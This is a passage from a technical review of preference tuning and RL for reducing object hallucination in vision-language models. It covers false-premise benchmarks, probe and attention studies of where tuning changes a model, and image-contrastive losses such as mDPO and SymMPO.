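The last question tests whether the model rejects the false premise. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected it only 5.9 percent of the time, although when asked directly about the likely but absent object, it correctly said the object was absent 58.5 percent of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected the false premise 58.0 percent of the time and answered the direct question correctly 85.3 percent of the time. Its score on the direct question may be slightly too high, because the same model was also used to check the benchmark's uncertain labels.

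Tuning LLaVA with SENTINEL, a method that applies DPO to single sentences, reduced hallucinations in its captions but did not make it better at rejecting false premises. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0 to 9.0 percent. The tuned model rejected 4.8 percent of the false premises, slightly fewer than before. SENTINEL also made almost no difference to the rejection rates of Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

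Khayatan and colleagues then trained models directly on this problem with HalluVL-DPO. The method uses 20,000 examples based on generated pictures, including questions with true and false premises. The model itself generates most of the chosen and rejected responses, after a correct or an incorrect hint about the picture's contents. A weighted version multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a score from 1 to 3 (rescaled within each question type), so that pairs with a clearer difference in meaning count more. Training updates only the language model, using LoRA.

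They also tested the models on CP-Bench, an existing benchmark that contains questions with true premises as well as false ones. The results for the weighted version were:

| Model | False premises rejected, HalluScope | False premises rejected, CP-Bench | True premises accepted, CP-Bench | Present objects recognised | Likely but absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 5.9% | 0.5% | 100% | 94.9% | 58.5% |
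| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 84.7% | 73.5% | 72.4% | 84.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 58.0% | 19.2% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 82.8% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 64.4% | 28.8% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 75.3% | 52.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% | 82.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved less, perhaps because its training pairs came from Qwen2-VL-7B and not from its own responses. The newer Qwen3-VL rejected 81.6 percent of HalluScope's false premises without HalluVL-DPO. Khayatan and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out of the main comparison because its heavier post-training would make their method's effect hard to isolate.

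The changes on HallusionBench were much smaller. Khayatan and colleagues report the sum of three of its accuracies, so the maximum score is 300. With weighted HalluVL-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 81.4 to 87.8, Qwen2-VL-7B from 151.2 to 153.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 165.9 to 167.3. The decoding method VCD raised LLaVA's score to 103.0 without training. The sum doesn't show whether a model got more complete pairs right or just more single questions.

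### Distrust of the prompt and the habit of answering "no"

A model can score well on questions with false premises by checking the picture or by learning to reject every premise, and those scores alone don't show which it did. HalluScope's scoring adds to the problem because it counts an uncertain or ambiguous answer as a successful rejection. The questions with true premises are therefore an essential control.

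All three models did worse on that control after tuning. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted every true premise before tuning but rejected more than a quarter of them afterward, so tuning did make it somewhat too ready to reject premises. But the tuned model still accepted 72.4 percent of true premises, compared with 26.5 percent of false ones. That gap of 46 points was under one point before tuning. The gap also grew from 7 to 45 points on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 11 to 28 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A model that rejected premises regardless of the picture would have no gap, so the tuned models' answers depended on what the picture showed.

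Even so, the image term may not have grown. Suppose a base model's log-odds of accepting a premise are 8 when the object is present and 5 when it is absent. The model accepts both almost every time, and the acceptance rates differ by less than one percentage point. If tuning lowers both values by 6.5, they become 1.5 and −1.5, and the model accepts 82 percent of true premises and 18 percent of false ones. The image changes the log-odds by 3 both before and after tuning, but the shift in the text term gives that difference a much larger effect on the acceptance rate. This is an improvement for users, but it doesn't require the model to give the image more weight.

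The results on the direct questions fit this explanation. In the table, LLaVA-1.5-7B became much better at denying likely but absent objects and worse at recognising present ones. Its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell these two kinds of object apart, barely changed, from 1.85 before tuning to 1.90 after. Sensitivity also changed little for Qwen2-VL-7B (2.55 to 2.44) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2.43 to 2.47). Like the earlier POPE figures, these assume normally distributed evidence.

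The choice of training pairs can move a model along this trade-off. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on either 9,000 pairs whose responses differed moderately or 9,000 whose responses differed clearly. The chosen response denied an object more often in the clear pairs. Training on the clear pairs raised the share of false premises rejected from 64.0 to 81.1 percent, but the model recognised only 74.7 percent of present objects, compared with 88.4 percent after training on the moderate pairs. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 1.89 and 1.86.

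A better control would apply Lee's POPE method to questions with premises. It would score two fixed replies to each question, one accepting the premise and one rejecting it, and compare the tuned model with a base model shifted to accept premises equally often. If the tuned model still did better, it would have learned more than a general readiness to reject premises. Khayatan and colleagues don't report this test, and it seems no one has published it for any model tuned to reject false premises.

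## What changes inside the model

Preference tuning might lead the vision encoder to extract better features, make the language model draw more on the same features, or just make the last layers less likely to output "yes". All of these changes can produce the same answers, so researchers also measure what happens inside the model. Most of their measurements show where information is or where it could flow, but not whether the model uses it.

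### What the measurements can show

In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted sum:

$$o=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

The attention weights $a_j$ add up to 1, and $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ supplies. An attention share is the sum of the weights on the image tokens. It leaves out $v_j$, so it can be high even when the image tokens contribute little.

Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change to each part of the image features would change a chosen score, such as the probability of an answer, and shows the result as a heat map over the picture. The map doesn't measure the effect of removing an object. When a model is almost certain that it sees a fork, slightly altering the fork's features may barely affect the answer's probability, even though covering the fork would reverse the answer.

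MM-SHAP estimates what share of an output comes from the text and what share from the image. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. For an input with only two parts, a text $x$ and an image $m$, the image's contribution is

$$\phi_m=\tfrac12\big[f(m)-f(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x,m)-f(x)\big]$$

where $f$ is the model's score when it receives only the parts in brackets. MM-SHAP does this for single words and image patches, adds up the absolute values on each side, and divides by the total.

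Such a share can mislead when comparing a model before and after tuning. In the earlier fork example, the base model had a text term of −0.5 and an image term of +1.0. If those are the two contributions, the image's share is 1.0/1.5, or 67 percent. Model A had a text term of +1.5 and the same image term, so the image's share is 1.0/2.5, or 40 percent. The share fell by 27 points, although the image affected the answer as much as before.

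A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the image from the model's internal state. If it succeeds, the state contains that fact in an easily readable form. The model may still not use the fact in its answer. For example, Hong and Quan's classifiers detected a blank image even though it had little effect on the answer.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. For example, they can replace a layer's state for one photo with its state for another, or push attention towards the image tokens. Swapping the photo does the same kind of test on the input. MM-SHAP also changes the input, but it converts the results into shares, which hides how large each effect was.

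### DPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, make the strongest case that preference tuning can improve vision itself. They combined Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) with SigLIP2 vision encoders (86 million to 1 billion) and trained the resulting models on 3.2 million ordinary instruction examples. They then trained each model further on the same 20,000 preference pairs, using either DPO, with both the chosen and rejected responses, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with only the chosen ones. Both methods updated all parameters, including the vision encoder's.

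The pairs came from a general preference dataset that includes science questions, documents and geometry. The dataset wasn't designed to reduce hallucinations, so the results may not apply to the methods in the rest of this literature.

Song and colleagues tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four groups. With the 400-million-parameter encoder, DPO's advantage over SFT, in percentage points, was:

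| Language model | General questions | Text and charts in images | Vision-centred questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.5 | +2.6 | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.2 | +3.1 | +4.2 | +1.2 |

The advantage was largest on questions that depend on visual detail and smallest on knowledge questions, which depend more on the language model's ability in science and mathematics.

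The vision encoders were then detached and tested without the language model. A probe classified ImageNet photos from the features that the encoder and projector produced. For the SigLIP2-L encoder trained with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe was right 50.5 percent of the time after DPO and 48.5 percent after SFT. Another probe, which labelled each patch of a picture with the object it showed, had 30.9 percent recall after DPO and 30.2 percent after SFT. Encoders trained with larger language models also scored higher. After DPO, ImageNet accuracy was 4.4 points higher for an encoder trained with the 7B model than for one trained with the 0.5B model.

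To test whether a language model benefits from the better features, which probes can't show, Song and colleagues also froze the trained encoders and attached each to a fresh Qwen2.5-1.5B. The new model averaged 52.4 percent on the 16 benchmarks with the original 400-million-parameter encoder, 54.6 percent with the encoder from the SFT version, and 55.6 percent with the encoder from the DPO version. Both trained encoders had also been trained on the 3.2 million instruction examples, so DPO accounts for about one point of the 3.2-point gain.

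### Whether DPO helped or fine-tuning hurt

Nearly all of these comparisons are between DPO and SFT. Song and colleagues chose this design because earlier papers compared DPO models with models that had received less training. The comparison is fair for choosing between the two methods, but it doesn't show how DPO changed the model it started from. The paper gives no probe score for an encoder just before this last stage. Where DPO scores higher, it could be because DPO improved vision or because SFT damaged it.

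Several of the paper's results suggest that SFT did some damage. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO on 3,000 pairs gave an average score of 60.4 percent, and 40,000 pairs raised this only to 61.3. SFT scored 56.4 percent after 3,000 examples and 59.5 after 40,000. At the paper's batch size of 256, one pass through 3,000 pairs takes about 12 small updates, which are unlikely to have transformed the model's vision. The model therefore probably scored close to 60 percent before DPO or SFT, and SFT on 3,000 examples probably lowered its score.

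The style of the training responses also affected the gap between DPO and SFT. When 80 percent of the examples were long or contained special reasoning markers, the 3B model's average score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2 percent, while its score after DPO remained stable. When Song and colleagues instead kept only chosen responses of under 30 words, DPO's advantage on text and charts shrank from 3.3 points to 0.1. Most of that change came from ChartQA, a chart question set, where the SFT score rose from 58.5 to 65.7 percent. DPO's advantage on vision-centred questions stayed at 2.2 points, so response style doesn't explain all of its advantage.

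One of the largest gaps between DPO and SFT was on MMLU, a text-only test of academic knowledge, where the 1.5B model scored 46.8 percent after DPO and 34.7 percent after SFT. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data overlapped with MMLU's subjects, and the two versions did about equally well on two other text-only tests. But a 12-point gap on a test without images makes it harder to attribute DPO's advantage specifically to vision.

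An advantage on text and charts doesn't require a better encoder either. Song and colleagues compared LLaVA-RLHF, whose encoder stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, with an SFT version of the same model. LLaVA-RLHF scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts and 1.3 points higher on vision-centred questions.

The results on NaturalBench are more relevant to image reliance. This benchmark pairs each question with two images that have different answers, and one of its scores counts a question only if the model answers correctly for both images. On that score, the 1.5B model reached 50.9 percent after DPO and 40.4 percent after SFT. The images therefore made more difference to the DPO version's answers. Its image term may have been larger, or it may have been less prone to giving the same answer for both images.

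On POPE, the 1.5B model had almost the same F1 score after DPO (86.6) as after SFT (86.5). If half the questions concern present objects, as is usual, its sensitivity was 2.5 after DPO and 2.4 after SFT. The gap in sensitivity was larger for the 0.5B model, which scored 2.5 after DPO and 2.2 after SFT. A model trained with DPO on general preference data can therefore distinguish present from absent objects somewhat better than one trained with SFT, but it is unknown how either compares with the base model.

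### What the gradient maps show

Song and colleagues also used a form of Grad-CAM to compare DPO with SFT. They trained a model on a single example and, around the twentieth step, measured how strongly the training loss depended on each part of the encoder's features. In their examples, the DPO gradients concentrated on regions relevant to the question, while the SFT gradients were more scattered. They suggest that contrasting two responses gives the encoder a more precise training signal.

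The loss functions alone could produce much of this difference. For image features $A$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\nabla_A\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$$

$$\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-k\,\big[\nabla_A\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_A\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where $k$ is a positive number that depends on β and the current margin. (SFT normally averages over tokens, which only rescales its gradient.) The DPO gradient is a difference, so a region that affects both responses equally drops out. In one example, both responses describe a woman in a coat holding a baby stroller. One infers that she may be caring for a child, and the other adds that the stroller looks empty. The parts of the picture that support the shared description largely cancel, which leaves the parts that bear on the disagreement.

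This is an advantage of DPO as a training signal, but these maps show where the training gradient on the features is large, not which regions the trained model relies on. If the gradient on the stroller is large, the final model may have learned to use the stroller, or it may have learned to avoid the word "empty".

The advantage also seems to depend on the question. When the prompt asked for a detailed description of the photo, both methods produced gradients spread over the whole image. Anti-hallucination tuning relies heavily on such prompts, so the sharper maps for specific questions may be of little use for understanding it.

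### Plots of internal representations

Two papers that use plots instead of probes are less favourable to DPO. In one, by Feng and colleagues, the plots show that intact images and images with important content removed still overlapped heavily after DPO. To make such images for their own training method, they created 30 versions of each picture, each with a random 9 percent masked, and kept the one that CLIP rated least similar to the original. If the plotted images were masked the same way, 91 percent of each picture was still visible, and one would expect heavy overlap even from a model that noticed the missing object.

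Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) made similar plots for LLaVA-1.6-7B in *CHiP*. They had GPT-4 write a correct and a hallucinated description of each of 150 COCO images, then checked the correct ones by hand. They fed the images and descriptions to the model separately, recorded the state of the last token for each input, and reduced it to a few dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. After DPO, the points for the images were still far from those for their correct descriptions.

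The paper contradicts itself about the descriptions. According to a figure caption, DPO has difficulty separating correct descriptions from hallucinated ones, but according to the later discussion, the DPO model can tell them apart. Neither result would show that the model checked a description against a picture, because it never received the two together. Any separation must have come from clues in the text, such as unusual details or wording typical of GPT-4's invented errors. Better separation could therefore be a sign of the text shortcuts that Li and colleagues found in reward models.

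The distance between a model's states for an image and for its description is also hard to interpret. The last token of an image and the last token of a sentence have different functions in a language model, so a model could use an image well without giving the two tokens similar states.

### Frozen encoders and different data

One possible reason why these plots look so different from Song and colleagues' results is that they trained the vision encoder, which most preference tuning freezes. Fu and colleagues tested whether this matters by running DPO on LLaVA-1.6-7B with the encoder frozen and with it trainable. They used 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V:

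| LLaVA-1.6-7B | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, real objects mentioned | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.6% | 61.0% | 14.1% |
| DPO, one encoder setting | 38.9% | 61.0% | 11.0% |
| DPO, the other setting | 38.3% | 61.6% | 10.1% |

The paper labels the two settings inconsistently, but according to its discussion, the trainable encoder gave the better results. The difference is small either way, and DPO achieved most of its improvement in both settings. DPO therefore doesn't need to train the encoder to reduce hallucinations on this data. But these scores are from captions, not probes of the encoder, so the encoder might have changed in ways that the captions don't show.

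The data could matter more. When two responses differ in one visible detail, the encoder receives a useful signal about it. RLHF-V contains many corrections of this kind, but Li and colleagues' reward models could usually pick the preferred response without the images. No similar text-only test seems to exist for the pairs Song and colleagues used, so it isn't clear that their data required the images more.

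Song and colleagues found better features after DPO than after SFT, while Feng and colleagues found little visible difference between a DPO model and its base model. These findings could both be true if DPO left the encoder nearly unchanged and SFT made it worse. Consistent with this, Nam and Jeong found that the probe accuracy of ViPSy's encoder barely changed after tuning. Their test is one of the few before-and-after probes in anti-hallucination tuning.

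A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model with a trainable vision encoder, one on general preference pairs and the other on anti-hallucination pairs, and probe the encoder before and after each run. Another run without the images would show how much of any change came from the text.

### Where RL with verifiable rewards changes a model

Studies of RL with verifiable rewards offer more before-and-after measurements. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four tasks, rewarding it for completing each one: two grid puzzles (FrozenLake and Sokoban), arithmetic with picture cards (EzPoints) and a search for objects in 3D rooms (Navigation). After 150 training steps, the model's success rate had risen from 16 to 78 percent in FrozenLake and from 13 to 80 percent in Sokoban.

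The model also answered simple questions about single screenshots, such as how many holes or boxes there were. Its accuracy rose by up to 11 points, although the reward never depended directly on these questions. SFT on 2,400 expert playthroughs per task brought no such improvement.

To find out where the change occurred, they trained probes to answer the same questions from the vision encoder's output and from two layers of the language model. They repeated this at 11 points during training:

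| Task | Vision encoder, range during training | Middle layer, start and end | Last layer, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 65.6–68.9% | 80.6% → 91.7% | 80.6% → 85.6% |
| Sokoban | 20.7–23.6% | 47.9% → 63.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

The encoder's scores stayed roughly level, while the language model's rose, mostly early in training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3-VL-4B in FrozenLake and found the same pattern.

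Even before training, the probes, which are small classifiers, did better on the language model's layers than on the encoder's output. The language model gets all its information about the screenshot from the encoder, so it must have put that information into a form that the probes could use more easily. An unchanged encoder score therefore means that the relevant facts became no easier to extract from the encoder's output. The encoder may still have changed in other ways, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

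The FrozenLake results also show that a model can fail to use much of the information it has. Before training, a probe on the middle layer got 80.6 percent of the questions right, while the model itself got only 28.9 percent right. The probe had an advantage because it had been trained on similar questions. Still, the model's main problem was clearly not that its encoder had missed the holes.

Song and colleagues also tested RL on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using a different task, and found that the encoder scored 53.9 percent on ImageNet after RL and 52.0 percent after SFT. Encoder scores stayed level in Zhang and colleagues' study, which suggests that this gap may arise because SFT degrades the encoder while RL mostly preserves it.

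### Pushing attention towards the image

Zhang and colleagues suspected that RL helped by directing more attention to the image. For image and text tokens separately, they divided the average attention per token by the average over all tokens. During training, this ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 for image tokens and fell from 2.698 to 2.660 for text tokens. If every token is either an image token or a text token, these ratios imply that image tokens made up about 72 percent of the input and that their share of all attention rose from about 24 to 26 percent.

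They tested the idea with an intervention on the untrained model. It adds a constant λ to the attention score of every image token before the scores become weights:

$$a_j\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+\lambda M_j\right)$$

Here $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ is the normal score for token $j$, and $M_j$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. The bias multiplies the ratio of image attention to text attention by $e^\lambda$ and changes no weights in the model. Accuracy on the screenshot questions was:

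| Bias added to the untrained model | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| Towards image tokens, later layers | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Towards image tokens, earlier layers | 31.7% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 79.0% |
| Towards text tokens, later layers | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

Biasing the later layers towards the image improved results on all four tasks, and biasing them towards the text worsened results on three. This is causal evidence that attention to the image affects the answers, which a change in attention share alone could not provide. The gains are small, though. The percentages fit test sets of 180, 180, 140 and 800 questions, in which case the model would have answered 9, 2, 4 and 14 more questions correctly.

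The intervention also changed attention much more than RL did. RL's rise from 24 to 26 percent corresponds to a λ of about 0.07. The smallest non-zero value Zhang and colleagues tried was 0.25, which would raise the share to about 29 percent. The comparison is rough, because RL's shift was larger in the later layers than on average, but it leaves open whether RL's small shift could have produced the same benefit. The intervention and RL can also give similar scores without working in the same way. On Qwen3-VL-4B, adding the bias without any training raised FrozenLake accuracy from 42.2 to 53.3 percent, slightly above the 51.9 percent it reached through RL.

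### When the reward depends weakly on perception

RL does not always improve how a model reads an image. As described earlier, Ye and colleagues found that training on geometry problems made Qwen2.5-VL-3B worse at reading points from a plot. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation: a reward for the final answer may depend only weakly on whether the model read the image correctly.

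Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B on pictures of Sudoku grids and of graphs whose connected points must have different colours. The models had to transcribe each picture into text and then solve the problem. The researchers could therefore score the transcription by itself, and test the reasoning separately by giving the models a correct transcription.

RL improved reasoning more than transcription in every case. Across thousands of sampled responses, the reward correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct transcription (0.34 to 0.43). The model gets no reward for a perfect transcription if its reasoning then fails. In the graph task, it can also get the full reward after missing a connection in its transcription, because its colouring may still be valid.

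Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the reward. When they also rewarded correct transcription, Qwen3-VL-2B transcribed 25.4 percent of the graphs correctly instead of 22.6 percent, and its final accuracy rose from 18.8 to 22.4 percent. Its reasoning score fell from 31.0 to 30.0 percent. The extra reward helped in three of the four combinations of model and task, but it lowered InternVL3.5-2B's final accuracy on Sudoku from 40.2 to 38.6 percent.

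On tasks other than these puzzles, a larger model judged whether Qwen3-VL-2B's description of an image was faithful and sufficient to answer the question. Adding this judgement to the reward raised accuracy on picture-heavy mathematics problems from 27.4 to 28.7 percent and on MMMU-Pro from 24.2 to 25.1 percent. HallusionBench accuracy stayed at 63.6 percent.

### What carries over to preference tuning

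The weak link between reward and perception doesn't carry over directly to anti-hallucination preferences, which usually depend on whether a description is accurate, with no long chain of reasoning in between. But labels such as CHAIR-DPO's also favour responses that name fewer objects, so a model can learn to name fewer objects without getting better at reading images.

Wu and colleagues' method of checking a reward can also be applied to preference pairs. One could calculate how closely the labels track the accuracy of claims about the image, and how closely they track features such as length or the number of objects named. If the labels track the number of objects almost as closely as they track accuracy, training on them does little to favor using the image over the shortcut.

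The effect of preference tuning also depends on how the two responses in a pair differ. In Wu and colleagues' SFT experiments, the transcription made up only about 2 percent of the training text and received a correspondingly weak training signal. In DPO, by contrast, opening words shared by both responses have the same probability in each and cancel out of the margin. If the responses differ only in "a fork" and "a cup", most of the training signal falls on those words and the text after them. Two separately sampled captions differ in many places, and only some of those differences concern what is in the picture.

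The probe results suggest looking for changes in the language model, especially when the encoder is frozen. RL improved the language model's use of visual information in Zhang and colleagues' games, where the model had to locate holes and boxes precisely to get the reward. A model can often satisfy a caption preference by leaving an object out, so preference tuning may not produce the same change.

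Researchers could test this by copying a preference-tuned model's weights into the base LLaVA-1.5-7B, one group of layers at a time, and repeating Lee's image-swap test after each step. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO would be useful to compare because they lower CHAIRi by similar amounts, but only RLAIF-V scored above zero on image dependence. If a few layers from RLAIF-V reproduced that score, researchers could replace the image information reaching those layers with information from another photo and see whether the preference for real objects disappeared. Wu and colleagues point to a February 2026 paper, *What Does RL Improve for Visual Reasoning?*, that localises the internal changes caused by RL, but no one seems to have published such a test for anti-hallucination tuning, on LLaVA-1.5 or on a newer model.

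## Training objectives that reward dependence on the image

The DPO loss falls just as much when the text term grows as when the image term does. Several methods therefore add a second loss that rewards the model for giving the same response a higher probability with the right image than with an altered one. A preference that doesn't depend on the image can't lower this loss.

### One response, two images

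An early version comes from Wang and colleagues, whose training runs without images had led them to the idea of unconditional preference. Their method, mDPO, pairs the original image $m_w$ with an altered copy $m_l$ that fits the chosen response $y_w$ less well. Its conditional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

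This is the DPO loss with a second image in place of the second response. The text-only probability of $y_w$ is the same for both images, so it cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi(y_w\mid m_l,x)}=\ell(y_w;m_w,x)-\ell(y_w;m_l,x)$$

The loss falls when tuning makes this difference larger than it was in the reference model.

Suppose a caption mentions a cup, and the altered photo hides it. The base model gives "cup" a probability of 0.3 with the full photo and 0.2 with the altered one. If tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.1, their ratio rises from 1.5 to 6. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. But probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05 give the same ratio and loss, even though the model is no more likely than before to mention the cup with the full photo.

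A third loss in mDPO, the anchor, works against this second outcome. It falls when the model being trained gives the chosen response a higher probability, given the original image, than the reference model does. Wang and colleagues added it because ordinary DPO often makes the chosen response less likely. The full objective is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the conditional loss and the anchor.

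### Results for mDPO

They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on the same 10,000 pairs with ordinary DPO and with mDPO:

| Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | Its false-premise questions | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.11 | 0.83 | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 1.50 | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 4.17 | 37.7% | 67.4% |

About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from 12 questions with false premises. A model could do well on those by learning to contradict its questions, but that should have hurt it on the other 84. The average score on those 84 rose from 2.39 to 2.79, so some of the improvement is probably real.

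The AMBER results are harder to interpret because the share of real objects that Bunny mentioned also fell by 8.2 points. Wang and colleagues call this drop minor compared with the gains. Without a stopping curve for Bunny, we can't tell how much hallucinations would have fallen if the base model had just mentioned fewer objects.

LLaVA-1.5-7B did not show this trade-off. mDPO reduced the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 34.7 to 24.5 percent and raised coverage from 51.8 to 52.4 percent. Ordinary DPO left hallucinations almost unchanged and raised coverage to 55.1 percent.

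This pattern did not hold on other data. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and mDPO, and combined coverage and the share of correct object mentions into an F1 score. On AMBER, the base model scored 65.0, DPO 64.9 and mDPO 64.7. Both methods roughly halved the CHAIR score, but they also reduced coverage, which cancelled the benefit.

Wang and colleagues also varied the altered image used to train Bunny:

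| Altered image | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO and anchor only) | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| A random other image | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| MoCo v2 augmentation, meant to produce similar images | 2.82 | 32.3% |

Their explanation is that random images are too easy to tell from the original, while the MoCo v2 images may not be clearly worse. The crop percentages could be the share of the picture kept or the share removed, though a remark that the 0–20% crops contain "insufficient visual information" suggests the share kept. If so, the most effective altered image was a small, enlarged fragment, which a model could learn to recognise as damaged. Random photos lack this clue, and using them did not reduce hallucinations in captions.

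### A term that no longer cancels

DPO gets rid of the normalising term *Z* by subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same image. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that this step fails when the images differ. The term is

$$Z(m,x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,\exp\!\big(r(m,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

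and it depends on the image. Let $u$ be the expression inside the brackets of the conditional loss. Deriving the loss in full gives

$$\mathcal{L}^*=-\log\sigma(u+c),\qquad c=\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,x)}{Z(m_l,x)}$$

Wang and colleagues' loss leaves out $c$, which nobody can compute in practice because *Z* sums over every possible response.

The leftover term $c$ changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. The correct weight on the gradient is $\sigma(-u-c)$, but the conditional loss omits $c$ and uses $\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training $u$ is 0, so the conditional loss gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be 0.27 for a pair with $c = 1$ and 0.73 for a pair with $c = -1$, so the conditional loss would give the first pair too much weight and the second too little.

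Whether this is an error depends on what the reward means. Preferences between responses to one image don't determine $c$, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to that image changes *Z* but not the preferences. One can therefore define a new reward

$$r'(m,x,y)=r(m,x,y)-\beta\log Z(m,x)$$

which leads to the same best model and has a normalising term of exactly 1 for every image. With $r'$, $c$ is always 0. Leaving out the term thus amounts to assuming that preferences between images follow $r'$. The assumption may be wrong, but the algebra is consistent.

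Luo and colleagues instead defend a similar loss by proving that it is an upper bound on the RLHF loss. But lowering an upper bound doesn't always lower the quantity it bounds, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training on this loss reduces the RLHF loss.

### Symmetric pairs

The remedy that Liu and colleagues proposed in June 2025, SymMPO, goes back to comparing responses. It takes two similar photos, $m$ and $m'$, and a good response to each, $y$ and $y'$. The model should prefer $y$ for the first photo and $y'$ for the second. If $G(m)$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$ given photo $m$, the loss is

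$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[G_\theta(m)-G_{\text{ref}}(m)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta[G_\theta(m')-G_{\text{ref}}(m')]\big)$$

Each half involves only one image, so *Z* cancels as it does in ordinary DPO.

The loss's second advantage, which matters more for image reliance, is that the text gives no clue about which response to prefer, because each is chosen once and rejected once. In the earlier fork example, Model A raised its text term by 2 and left the image term alone. With β = 0.1, its symmetric loss over the two photos would rise from 1.386 to 1.396, because the loss rises a little more on one photo than it falls on the other. Model B strengthened its image term by 2 in the right direction for each photo, which would lower the loss to 1.196. Ordinary DPO on the first photo alone would give both models the same loss.

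To build the pairs, Liu and colleagues used CLIP to find each photo's nearest neighbour in the dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-32B captioned the photos, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 used the captions to sort the claims in sampled responses and rewrite them. SymMPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and the anchor, and adds a small penalty when the margins for the two photos differ in size. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with all three methods trained on 21,400 examples, were:

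| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench | AMBER yes/no accuracy | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.26 | 71.8% | 56.5% |
| DPO | 2.44 | 71.3% | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 80.6% | 19.9% |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 82.6% | 19.5% |

Both methods that compare images did worse than DPO on captions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the automatic captions missed fine details, which introduced errors into the pairs. But DPO also used responses built with the same captions, so those errors alone don't explain why it did best.

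The symmetric loss also accounts for less of the improvement than the table suggests. With only this loss removed, AMBER accuracy was still 81.7 percent, and the Object HalBench hallucination rate fell slightly, to 18.1 percent. The loss helped most clearly on MMHal-Bench, where the score dropped to 2.53 without it.

### Both images in one prompt

IC-VCO, from May 2026, puts both photos into a single prompt. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, show the model the pair $M=[m,m']$ and add an instruction to answer about the first or the second image. Let $\hat{x}$ be the question plus the instruction pointing to $m$, and let $G$ again be the margin of $y$ over $y'$. The main loss is then

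$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_\theta(M,\hat{x})-G_{\text{ref}}(M,\hat{x})\,]\big)$$

A second loss points to $m'$ and reverses the preference. Both responses always have the same two images and instruction, so *Z* cancels.

Users normally supply one image, so the method also trains with ordinary DPO on single images. When the two-image preference is correct and more confident than the single-image preference, an additional loss moves the single-image preference towards it.

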